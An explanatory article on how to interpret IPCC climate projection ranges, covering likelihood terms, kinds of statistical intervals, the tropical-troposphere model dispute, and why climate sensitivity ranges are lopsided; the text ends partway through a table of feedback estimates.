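# How to read a climate projection range: error bounds and the likelihood of outcomes near the edges

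## What a climate projection range contains

A climate projection is an estimate of how the climate will change if greenhouse gas emissions follow an assumed path. It usually consists of a central estimate, which is the best single guess, and a range, whose lower and upper values are called its edges. The most widely used projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* projects warming of 2.7 °C for 2081–2100 under SSP2-4.5, an intermediate emissions scenario, with a "very likely" range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

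Most of the words in that statement have a technical meaning. "Warming" is the increase in average global surface temperature from 1850–1900 to 2081–2100. The earlier period is the first with good enough measurements across the globe, and it is usually used to represent the pre-industrial climate. "Very likely" is the IPCC's term for a probability of at least 90%. The whole statement applies only if emissions follow SSP2-4.5.

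### From a scenario to a range

A scenario is an assumed path of future emissions. In SSP2-4.5, which starts in 2015, carbon dioxide emissions stay near their current level until the middle of the century. "SSP2" is the second of the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, a set of storylines about how societies and economies develop. The "4.5" is the approximate forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance that warms or cools the planet. Greenhouse gases warm it by trapping heat, while aerosols, fine particles largely from burning fuel, mostly cool it. By 2019, human activity had produced a forcing of about 2.7 watts per square metre relative to 1750.

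How much warming a given forcing causes depends largely on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. A doubling produces a forcing of about 3.93 watts per square metre, so a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre is equivalent to about 1.15 doublings. By a rough calculation, that forcing would eventually warm the planet by about 3.4 °C if the sensitivity is 3 °C, 2.3 °C if it is 2 °C, and 5.7 °C if it is 5 °C. Warming late this century will be smaller because the oceans take centuries to warm fully, but the uncertainty in sensitivity affects it too.

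Climate models do this calculation properly, simulating the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice step by step. Research groups run their own models on the same scenarios, and the collected runs form an ensemble. For SSP2-4.5, the ensemble behind the 2021 report contained one run from each of 33 models. *Future Global Climate* (Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, 2021), the report's chapter on projections, gives the ensemble's average warming for 2081–2100 as 2.9 °C, with the middle 90% of runs between 2.1 and 4.0 °C.

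The published numbers differ from these because, for the first time in an IPCC report, the temperature range did not come from the ensemble alone. Half the weight went to model results that three research teams had adjusted using the warming observed so far. The other half went to an emulator, a much simpler model, run with the assessed values of climate sensitivity. The central estimate fell from 2.9 to 2.7 °C and the upper edge from 4.0 to 3.5 °C, while the lower edge stayed at 2.1 °C. The upper edge fell because some of the newer models have a higher climate sensitivity than the other evidence supports.

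The range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C is therefore an expert assessment rather than a direct model output. Lee and colleagues found no universal, robust method for weighting the models in an ensemble, and wrote that expert judgement has to enter. One such judgement was to weight the adjusted models and the emulator equally. There are other ways to turn model spread into an assessed range, and some give much weaker grounds for assigning the range a probability.

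### Which uncertainties the range includes

Climate projections differ for three reasons. People may emit more or less than a scenario assumes. Models respond differently to the same forcing, because scientists don't fully understand clouds, oceans and other parts of the climate system. The climate also has internal variability, which means fluctuations such as El Niño that occur without any external forcing.

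The range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C reflects mostly uncertainty about the climate's response, but also internal variability and uncertainty about how much the world had already warmed. Lee and colleagues first assessed the warming relative to 1995–2014, and got 1.8 °C with a range of 1.2 to 2.6 °C, which is 1.4 °C wide. To express this relative to 1850–1900, they added the warming between the two periods, 0.85 °C, which has its own range about 0.3 °C wide. Internal variability in a 20-year average adds a range about 0.15 °C wide.

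Independent uncertainties do not simply add up, since they will seldom all err in the same direction at once. The usual rule is to square the widths, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.4² + 0.3² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.44

The total is barely wider than the 1.4 °C that came from the response alone. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a sampling method that also allows for lopsided ranges. The published range therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to forcing. It would narrow with better knowledge of climate sensitivity, but hardly at all with better knowledge of El Niño.

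The range does not include uncertainty about emissions. The central estimate of warming for 2081–2100 is 1.4 °C under the lowest of the five scenarios that the IPCC used and 4.4 °C under the highest, a gap about twice the width of the SSP2-4.5 range. If emissions follow SSP2-4.5, the probability that the world will be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C warmer at the end of the century is at least 90%. The IPCC did not assess how likely or feasible any of the scenarios is, so its figures do not include an overall probability of warming in that range.

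The projections also assume a background level of volcanic activity but no major eruption this century, although at least one is likely according to the same chapter. One eruption would cool the world for a few years and would probably have little effect on a 20-year average, but several could lower it noticeably. The models took the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as given, although nobody knows exactly how much of what people emit will stay there. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this uncertainty on the highest-emissions scenario by having the models calculate the concentration from emissions. The spread in warming grew by only about 0.1 °C, and they left the assessed range unchanged. They did not try to include other possibilities, such as nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a breakthrough in fusion power.

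### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC gives its probability terms fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale that the IPCC used in its 2013 and 2021 reports.

| Term for a probable outcome | Probability | Its counterpart | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |
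| Very likely | at least 90% | Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Likely | at least 66% | Unlikely | at most 33% |

The middle category, "about as likely as not", covers probabilities from 33% to 66%. Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The categories overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so it is not an error to call an outcome with a probability of 65% "likely".

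In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so up to a third of the probability may lie outside a likely range. For climate sensitivity, the IPCC gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Both rest on the same evidence, but the second is twice as wide because its stated probability is higher. A reader who compares the widths of two ranges without checking their probability labels may wrongly conclude that one quantity is better known than another.

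The scale also doesn't specify how the remaining probability divides between the two sides. If 34% lies outside a likely range, there may be 17% below and 17% above, or 4% below and 30% above. The split matters to anyone planning for the worst case. Mastrandrea and colleagues urged authors to give separate information on the tails, the improbable values at either end, because risk depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Lee and colleagues do this for the SSP2-4.5 projection by defining the edges as the 5% and 95% points of the assessed distribution, which puts about 5% of the probability below 2.1 °C and 5% above 3.5 °C. They call warming above the upper edge "extremely unlikely", but add that nobody can rule it out.

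Confidence is a separate scale, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". It grades the support for a finding by the amount, type, quality and consistency of the evidence, and by how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so high confidence does not mean a probability of, say, 80%. For example, a forecaster can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The scale is also unrelated to the confidence intervals used in statistics.

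A single sentence sometimes uses both scales. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gives a very likely range of climate sensitivity from 2 °C (high confidence) to 5 °C (medium confidence). The probability applies to the whole range, but the evidence is firmer for the lower edge than for the upper edge. More often the confidence level is missing, because authors who state a probability may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high. This is why the table of projections has no confidence column. Under the guidance, authors who cannot assign a probability to a range should give only a confidence level.

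Even people who work with these documents mix up their percentages. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the history of the IPCC's wording, includes an exchange about the "main" driver of a warming trend, from the meeting where governments approved the 2021 summary sentence by sentence. The Saudi Arabian delegation argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely" rather than "very likely". On the IPCC's scale it corresponds to neither. The 50% was also a share of the warming rather than a probability, since the IPCC calls something the main driver of a change if it is responsible for more than half of it.

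### One range, one quantity

A range applies only to the quantity it was calculated for, and a small change in the definition gives a different range. The projection for the same scenario is 1.8 °C (1.2 to 2.6 °C) when measured from 1995–2014 instead of 1850–1900. The chapter by Lee and colleagues also gives 2.7 °C as the models' average warming over land alone since 1995–2014, with a range of 1.7 to 4.0 °C.

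Changing the definition from a 20-year average to a single year causes the most trouble. Averaging over 20 years cancels most internal variability, so it adds little to the published range. A single year includes all of it, which the IPCC puts at about ±0.25 °C. That range is 0.5 °C wide, more than three times the width for a 20-year average.

The greater variability of a single year makes little difference to the range at the end of the century, when uncertainty about the response is much larger, but it makes a good deal of difference for the present. The projection for 2021–2040 under SSP2-4.5 is 1.5 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 1.8 °C. The rule of squares reproduces this 0.6 °C width by combining 0.5 °C for the response, 0.3 °C for past warming and 0.15 °C for variability. Replacing the 0.15 °C with 0.5 °C increases the width to almost 0.8 °C, so a single year near the middle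 of the period would need a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9 °C. A year near the end would need a higher range because the world keeps warming. At the central rates Lee and colleagues give for 2010 to 2035, between 0.21 and 0.30 °C per decade, the last years of a 20-year period should be 0.2 to 0.3 °C warmer than its average.

A year at 1.85 °C would thus lie outside the published range for 2021–2040 without contradicting it. Similarly, the IPCC considers global warming to have reached the Paris climate agreement's 1.5 °C threshold only when a 20-year average exceeds it, so a single year above 1.5 °C is not enough. In 2021 Lee and colleagues estimated a 40% to 60% chance that any individual year would be above 1.5 °C by 2030. Months vary more than years, so a monthly figure, such as the one for November 2026, is even less comparable to the 20-year averages in the IPCC's table.

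The points above explain what the range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C refers to, but not how to reason with it. The end of this century will happen only once, so what does a probability of 90% mean for it? How much less likely is warming of 2.1 or 3.5 °C than warming of 2.7 °C? If the warming turns out to be close to an edge of the range, is that evidence for or against the projection?

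## What the stated percentage means

The meaning of a percentage attached to a range depends on the type of range. For a confidence interval, it is how often the method produces a range that contains the true value. For a credible interval, it is the probability that the unknown quantity lies inside the range. For a prediction interval, it is the probability that a future observation will fall inside the range. Climate reports contain all three types, often unlabeled.

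A coin example shows the differences with little arithmetic. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The coin's bias, the share of heads it would produce in an endless run of flips, is fixed but unknown. The best guess is 0.6, but what range should go with it?

### Three ranges from the same 100 flips

A confidence interval is a range made by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated uses, whatever the true value happens to be. To build one for the coin, call the bias p. The share of heads in n flips varies from one set of flips to the next, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 flips the shares closely follow a bell curve, so about 95% of them land within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Whenever the observed share is that close to p, p is equally close to the observed share. A range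 that extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the observed share will therefore contain p about 95% of the time. Since nobody knows p, the simplest method puts the observed share in its place:

standard deviation ≈ √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.049 ≈ 0.504 to 0.696

*The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2016) includes a more exact formula that avoids that substitution and gives 0.502 to 0.691.

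A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what someone believed before seeing the data. One simple prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Updating it means multiplying the prior probability of each possible bias p by the probability that such a coin would give 60 heads and 40 tails, which is proportional to p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The middle 95% of the new distribution runs from 0.502 to 0.691. Anyone who accepts the prior can say the bias has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

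A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, such as the number of heads in the next 100 flips. That number may differ from 60 because the bias is not really 0.6. It may also differ by luck, since even a coin with a bias of exactly 0.6 seldom gives exactly 60 heads. Each of these uncertainties has a standard deviation of about 4.9 heads, and they combine by the same rule of squares as the uncertainties in a climate projection:

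√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9

95% prediction interval ≈ 60 ± 1.96 × 6.9 ≈ 46 to 74 heads

The prediction interval for new flips is wider than the confidence interval for the coin's bias because it includes the randomness of the new flips as well as uncertainty about the bias. More data would reduce only the uncertainty about the bias. After a million flips with 60% heads, the confidence interval for the bias would be about 0.599 to 0.601, but the prediction interval for the next 100 flips would still be about 50 to 70 heads.

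Someone who used 0.504 to 0.696 to forecast the next 100 flips would be wrong about one time in six, rather than one in twenty. Readers make the same mistake when they apply a range for a 20-year average temperature to a single year.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

A method's coverage is the share of cases in which its ranges contain the true value. If the coin is fair, the simple method's range contains 0.5 whenever the 100 flips produce between 41 and 59 heads, which happens 94.3% of the time. Sixty heads gives a range of 0.504 to 0.696, which does not contain 0.5, so this range is one of the method's failures if the coin is fair. We cannot tell from the method's coverage whether this range is a failure.

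Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the true value has the stated probability of lying in one particular calculated range, and answered "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*).

"The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals" illustrates the problem with a lost submarine. The submarine is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. Two bubbles float up, each from a random point along the hull. The rescuers want a range with a 50% chance of containing the hatch, and one method is to take the stretch between the bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half the time they come from opposite sides and the hatch lies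 between them, which gives the method a coverage of exactly 50%.

Now suppose the bubbles appear half a metre apart. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both, so it could be anywhere along a 9.5-metre stretch. The range between the bubbles covers only 0.5 metres of that stretch, so it contains the hatch about 5% of the time when the bubbles are this close. If they appear 9 metres apart instead, they must have come from near the two ends, and the hatch is certainly between them. The stated 50% is wrong for both cases. The width of the range is misleading too, because the range is narrowest when the rescuers know least about where the hatch is.

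Other methods with 50% coverage give different results when the bubbles are half a metre apart. One uses a range that extends 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint between the bubbles, and this range contains the hatch 31% of the time. A credible interval based on a prior that treats all positions as equally probable covers the middle half of the 9.5 metres and contains the hatch 50% of the time. In confidence interval theory, a method is better if its ranges include false values less often. By that standard, the best method that Morey and colleagues compare is a trimmed version of the range between the bubbles, but it contains the hatch at most 5% of the time in this case.

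Many researchers treat a confidence level as the probability that the true value is in the range. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of psychologists and psychology students at Dutch universities. Respondents read about a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements about it true or false. The authors considered all six false, including the statement that the true mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4.

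| Group | Number analysed | Accepted the 95% probability statement | Average number of the six accepted | Rejected all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 442 | 58% | 3.51 | 2% |
| Master's students | 34 | 50% | 3.24 | 0% |
| Researchers | 118 | 59% | 3.45 | 3% |

The first-year students had not yet taken a course in statistical inference, and the researchers did about as well as they did.

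The survey probably overstates how many people hold a definite wrong belief. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that it included no correct statement and no "I don't know" option, so a student who had never heard of confidence intervals had to guess. They repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, adding two correct statements. The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements about equally often, as they would if they were guessing, while the master's students tended to favor the correct ones. When the researchers then asked 144 of the master's students which items they would rather have skipped, only 15 would have kept all their answers.

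García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also defend a version of the statement that most respondents accepted. A 95% method produces claims that "the mean lies between A and B", and 95% of those claims are true, so they consider it correct to say that a particular claim has a 0.95 probability of being true. Miller and Ulrich had earlier defended the respondents similarly. In reply, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) called such readings trivial restatements of the definition that imply nothing about where the true value lies.

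The submarine example supports the reply. The claim that the hatch lies between the bubbles is true for 50% of all pairs of bubbles, but for only 5% of pairs that are half a metre apart. The rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, so they would be foolish to use the 50% figure.

The misreading extends beyond one questionnaire. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. It also found that some of the studies had marked wrong answers as right.

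### When the two readings agree

Mistaking 95% confidence for 95% probability seldom misleads a reader much when there is plenty of data, little prior information and a well-behaved method. For the coin, the more exact confidence interval and the credible interval are both 0.502 to 0.691. Hoekstra and colleagues accept that the two kinds of interval can coincide under particular priors, but they still object to treating them as interchangeable.

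The confidence interval and the credible interval differ when there is strong prior information. Suppose the same coin had already given 500 heads in 1,000 earlier flips. With the same even prior and all 1,100 flips, the 95% credible interval is about 0.48 to 0.54. The confidence interval from the last 100 flips is still 0.504 to 0.696, but the probability that it contains the coin's bias is now only about 63%.

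Confidence and credible intervals also differ when data are scarce. If a coin gives no heads in ten flips, the simple formula returns a confidence interval from 0 to 0, as though the coin could never land heads. The credible interval under the even prior runs from 0.002 to 0.285. The two also differ when a visible feature of the data, such as the distance between the bubbles, shows that a particular range is more or less reliable than the method's average.

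Climate science often has strong prior information, from physics and from the distant past, so it matters whether a range is a confidence interval or a credible interval. The IPCC uses "likely" for both. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traced two statements in the 2013 report to their sources. The likely contribution of greenhouse gases to warming between 1951 and 2010, 0.5 to 1.3 °C, came from the confidence intervals of two studies. The likely range for climate sensitivity, then 1.5 to 4.5 °C, came from credible intervals. The 2021 report lists both kinds side by side as estimates of the same human-caused warming.

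Dethier concludes that "likely" in these reports is best read as a score for how well a statement fits the evidence, judged by whichever method was the best available. This describes the practice accurately, but such a score gives a planner less to act on than a probability would.

Like a prediction interval, the range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C for the end of the century concerns a future quantity and allows for internal variability. Its percentage expresses a judgement, as a credible interval's does, about how strongly the evidence supports warming within those limits if emissions follow the scenario. It can't be a frequency, since nobody can rerun the century.

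### The error of an average and the spread of the runs

A more consequential mistake in climate work is to confuse the spread of an ensemble with the standard error of its mean. The spread describes how much individual runs differ from one another, while the standard error describes how precisely the runs estimate their underlying average. If the runs are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the mean of n runs is s/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while s stays roughly the same.

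The 33 models behind the 2021 projection gave an average of 2.9 °C, with the middle 90% of runs between 2.1 and 4.0 °C. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation is about 0.58 °C and the standard error of the average is 0.58/√33, or about 0.1 °C. A 90% range for the average is then about 2.7 to 3.1 °C, much narrower than the range for the runs. Four times as many similar models would narrow it to about 2.8 to 3.0 °C without adding any knowledge about clouds or oceans.

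The narrow range describes the uncertainty in the models' average. Testing whether the real climate fits the models requires the spread of the runs. If the ensemble were perfect, the Earth would behave exactly like one more run and would typically differ from the average by about s, the standard deviation of the runs. With 100 runs, two standard errors are only 0.2 s, and on a bell curve about 16% of runs fall that close to the average. The Earth would fall outside the narrow range about 84% of the time even though the models were perfect, and adding more runs would raise that percentage.

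### The dispute over tropical warming

This confusion was central to a dispute about the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere over the tropics. In climate models it warms faster than the surface, because rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses. But some satellite and weather-balloon records showed little or no warming there since 1979. In 2007 David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer compared the observed trends with the average trend of 22 models and concluded that models and observations disagreed by a statistically significant amount. Singer went further and wrote that the result "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming".

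The test measured the gap between the observed trend and the models' average in standard errors of that average. This makes some sense because averaging many runs cancels most of their internal variability and gives a precise estimate of the warming caused by forcing. But the test treated the observed trend as exact, even though the observed record is a single run of the real climate, with its own sequence of El Niños.

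*Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (Santer, Thorne and colleagues, 2008) includes five runs of one Japanese model with the same physics and forcings. Their temperature trends for 1979–1999 ranged from 0.042 to 0.371 °C per decade. Chance also affects the observed trend in this way. Its standard error is large because warm and cool spells last for many months, so 252 months of data contain only about as much information as 16 independent months would.

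The lower-troposphere record from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a Californian research company, had a trend of 0.166 °C per decade, which was 0.049 below the model average of 0.215. The trends of the 19 models that Santer and colleagues used had a standard deviation of 0.092, so the standard error of their average was only about 0.02. The gap looked significant when only that error was counted, but the observed trend had a standard error of 0.13. The combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is about 0.13, much larger than the gap.

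Santer and colleagues applied both versions of the test to two layers of the atmosphere and two satellite records, one of them from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). Trends are in °C per decade, and a test result above about 2 counts as a significant disagreement.

| Record and layer | Observed trend | Model average | Douglass test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS, lower troposphere | 0.166 | 0.215 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
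| UAH, lower troposphere | 0.060 | 0.215 | 7.16 | 1.11 |
| RSS, mid-troposphere | 0.142 | 0.199 | 2.48 | 0.44 |
| UAH, mid-troposphere | 0.043 | 0.199 | 6.78 | 1.19 |

Every comparison failed the Douglass test and passed the corrected one. Santer and colleagues showed that the Douglass test was statistically unsound by generating artificial temperature series from the same random process, then treating one as the observations and the rest as models. A sound test at the 5% level should report a disagreement about 5% of the time. The Douglass test did so 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% with 100, the same figure as in the perfect ensemble above. The corrected test stayed within one or two percentage points of 5%.

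The range of two standard errors around the RSS trend contained 47 of the 49 individual model trends, but this is only weak support for the models. The range ran from about −0.10 to 0.43 °C per decade, so a model with no warming would also have fallen within it.

Santer and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the difference between surface and tropospheric warming. El Niño warms both together, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise and cuts the standard error to about 0.04 °C per decade. The models still passed with the RSS satellite record, with corrected results between 0.12 and 0.75 for four different surface records, but failed against all four with the UAH satellite record, with results between 2.68 and 3.52. The outcome therefore depended on which satellite record was right. Santer and colleagues favoured RSS because it agreed better with other satellite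 groups, newer balloon data and basic theory, but did not claim to have settled the matter.

As of 2026, comparisons of models with observations usually use the spread of the model runs rather than the standard error of their average. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page kept by climate scientists and last updated in January 2026, plots satellite records against the band that contains 95% of the runs. For the tropical troposphere, it uses 24 newer models and records from RSS, UAH and the US agency NOAA. It also separately plots the models whose warming response falls within the IPCC's likely range. Researchers still study why models and satellites differ in the rate of tropical warming. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues, for example, examined the roles of internal variability and forcing in a 2022 paper.

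## How likelihood is spread between the edges

The values inside a range are usually not all equally likely. If someone flips a fair coin 100 times, the most probable result is 50 heads, with a probability of about 8%. The probability of 40 heads is about 1.1%. Both results lie within the 95% range, which runs from 40 to 60 heads, yet 50 heads is about seven times as probable as 40. (That range actually holds 96.5% of the probability, because heads come in whole numbers and 41 to 59 falls just short of 95%.)

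Every sequence of 100 flips is equally probable, so the probability of a result depends only on how many sequences produce it. There are 2% fewer sequences with 49 heads than with 50 (a ratio of 50/51), and 34% fewer with 39 heads than with 40 (a ratio of 40/61). The probability hardly changes near the centre, then drops by a larger proportion with each step towards the edge and past it.

### From the centre to the edge

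Coin results closely follow a bell curve, for which a short formula gives the same comparison. A temperature can take any value, so its curve shows a probability density, which is the probability per degree. At a distance of z standard deviations from the centre, the density is proportional to exp(−z²/2). At the centre z is 0 and the expression equals 1, so

density at the centre ÷ density at the edge = exp(z²/2)

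The standard deviation for 100 flips is 5 heads, so 40 heads is two standard deviations below the centre. The formula gives a ratio of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the exact ratio is 7.3.

For any range on a bell curve, the stated probability determines z, and z determines the ratio.

| Probability inside the range | z at the edge | Centre-to-edge ratio | Density at the edge, as a share of the centre |
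|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 66% ("likely") | 0.954 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 90% ("very likely") | 1.645 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 6.8 | 15% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 28 | 4% |

The edges of a "likely" range are therefore still fairly probable. Each is almost two-thirds as likely as the central estimate, and up to a third of the probability lies outside the range. The edges of a 95% range are improbable compared with the centre, and those of a "very likely" range fall in between. These ratios don't depend on the width of the range in degrees. The centre of a 90% range is 3.9 times as likely as either edge, whether the range is 0.2 °C or 3 °C wide.

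The ratios depend on the bell curve. If every value in a range were equally likely, the ratio would be 1 whatever the stated probability. A bell curve arises when many small, independent influences add up, as with the number of heads in 100 coin flips. The uncertainty in a climate projection comes mostly from a few large sources, so the bell curve is only a first approximation.

### On the edge, near it and beyond it

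The probability of an edge can mean the chance of exactly that value, of a value close to it, or of a value beyond it. These chances can differ widely, as in the IPCC's projection for 2021–2040 under SSP2-4.5, which is 1.5 °C with a very likely range of 1.2 to 1.8 °C. If the distribution is a bell curve with 5% of the probability on either side of the range, its standard deviation is 0.3/1.645, or about 0.18 °C.

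| Chance that the warming is | Centre (1.5 °C) | Upper edge (1.8 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| that value, to the nearest 0.01 °C | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| within 0.05 °C of that value | 22% | 6% |
| above that value | 50% | 5% |

The probability of an exact value depends on the rounding. To the nearest hundredth of a degree, even the central estimate has a probability of only 2.2%, and finer rounding shrinks the probability of any value towards zero. A small probability for one exact value therefore means little unless compared with the probabilities of other values.

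The chance that warming falls near an edge of the range depends on how wide a band counts as near. For bands of equal width, warming is almost four times as likely to fall around the centre as around the upper edge, close to the ratio of 3.9 between the probability densities at those two points.

Planners often want to know the chance of passing the edge, which can be stated without rounding or choosing a band. If outcomes beyond either edge are equally likely, this chance is half of the probability outside the range. This is why the IPCC's wording changes when only one edge is at issue. The IPCC notes that an "extremely likely" limit, with a probability above 95%, corresponds to one side of a "very likely" range.

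### The cat's-eye picture

Scientific graphs usually show a range as a bar of even thickness, which doesn't show that some values are more likely than others. The psychologist Geoff Cumming proposed a "cat's eye" instead, which adds a bell curve and its mirror image along the bar so that the thickness at each point shows how likely that value is relative to the rest. A 95% cat's eye is thickest in the middle and narrows to 15% of that thickness at the ends. A 50% interval from the same data covers only the middle third of that range, and the figure is still 80% of its full thickness where the 50% interval ends.

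The bell curve also continues beyond the bar. Likelihood falls gradually across the edge, so the edge doesn't separate plausible values from implausible ones. In the projection for 2021–2040, warming of 1.79 °C is only about 20% more likely than warming of 1.81 °C, although the upper edge of the range lies between them.

*Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing to estimation* (Berner and Amrhein, 2022) makes the same case about confidence intervals in biology. It recommends a "compatibility curve", which stacks the intervals for every confidence level, from the widest at the bottom to the point estimate at the top. The curve shows how well each possible value fits the data. The fit declines steadily away from the estimate and keeps declining beyond the ends of the 95% interval.

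One of their examples is a simulated sample of 30 pairs of measurements, from a process with a true correlation of 0.45. The 95% interval includes zero, but zero is far from the peak of the curve, and values close to the estimate fit the data much better. Many researchers would still report finding no correlation, because the interval includes zero. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* adds that values just outside the limits are practically as compatible with the data as those just inside, while values far outside are much less compatible.

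The evidence against a value can be measured in bits, where each bit is as surprising as one head from a fair coin. If the true value were at the edge of a 95% confidence interval, a result at least as far away as the observed one would occur 5% of the time, which is slightly less likely than four heads in a row. Since log₂(1/0.05) is about 4.3, *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* puts the evidence against the limits of a 95% interval at 4.3 bits, and the evidence against the central estimate at zero. By the same calculation, there are 3.3 bits of evidence against the edge of a 90% interval and 1.6 against the edge of a 66% interval, which is less surprising than two heads in a row. A value just outside the 95% interval, at the edge of a 96% one, has 4.6 bits against it.

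The cat's eye misrepresents some confidence intervals. Morey and colleagues call it a fallacy to believe that values inside a confidence interval are always more likely than those outside. Some valid methods produce intervals that exclude almost every reasonable value. In their submarine example, when the two bubbles are half a metre apart, every hatch position along a 9.5-metre stretch fits the bubbles equally well. A cat's eye drawn over the half metre between the bubbles would wrongly show likelihood peaking in the middle and falling towards the edges.

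### Why climate ranges are lopsided

Many climate ranges are not symmetric like a bell curve. In both of the IPCC's ranges for climate sensitivity, 2.5 to 4 °C and 2 to 5 °C, the upper edge is twice as far from the best estimate of 3 °C as the lower edge. The range for the end-of-century projection of 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5 °C) also extends further above the central estimate (0.8 °C) than below it (0.6 °C).

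Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, traced the lopsidedness of climate sensitivity to feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that themselves add to the warming or reduce it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, and water vapour traps heat. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Suppose that feedbacks add a fixed fraction f of whatever the total warming turns out to be. Then

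warming = 1.2 + f × warming

and collecting the warming on one side gives

warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in warming. The warming is 2.4 °C when f is 0.5, 3 °C when it is 0.6, 4 °C when it is 0.7 and 6 °C when it is 0.8. Starting from 0.6, reducing f by 0.1 lowers the warming by 0.6 °C, while increasing it by 0.1 raises the warming by 1 °C, and a further increase of 0.1 adds another 2 °C. Even if scientists are as likely to have overestimated f as to have underestimated it, the range for the warming will therefore stretch further upwards than downwards.

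For an illustration, let f follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The range for f that holds the middle 90% of the probability is 0.6 ± 1.645 × 0.1, or about 0.436 to 0.764. Putting those two values into the formula gives the edges for the warming:

1.2 / (1 − 0.436) ≈ 2.1 °C and 1.2 / (1 − 0.764) ≈ 5.1 °C

| | Formula, with f = 0.6 ± 0.1 | IPCC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
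| Central estimate | 3.0 °C | 3 °C |
| Middle 66% / likely range | 2.4 to 3.9 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C |
| Middle 90% / very likely range | 2.1 to 5.1 °C | 2 to 5 °C |

The match is close because 0.6 and 0.1 are convenient choices. The formula explains why we should expect ranges of this shape, but the IPCC obtained its ranges by combining several lines of evidence, including the instrumental record and the climates of the distant past.

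The centre-to-edge ratio of 3.9 does not apply to a lopsided curve. In the illustration, the most likely warming is about 2.7 °C. The density is about half its peak value at the lower edge, 2.1 °C, and about one-twelfth at the upper edge, 5.1 °C. Yet 5% of the probability lies beyond each edge, spread over a few tenths of a degree below 2.1 °C and over several degrees above 5.1 °C.

On the scale of f, both edges are 3.9 times less likely than the centre. This ratio depends on the scale, because converting f to degrees stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others. The chance of passing each edge is 5% on either scale, so it is a safer figure to use when converting from one quantity to another.

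### Where the uncertainty in the feedbacks comes from

Roe and Baker quote estimates that Brian Soden and Isaac Held had made from a set of climate models in 2006.

| Feedback | Average contribution to f | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour, combined with changes in how temperature falls with height | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reflection of sunlight, mainly by snow and ice | 0.09 | 0.02 |
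| Total | 0.62 | 0.13 |

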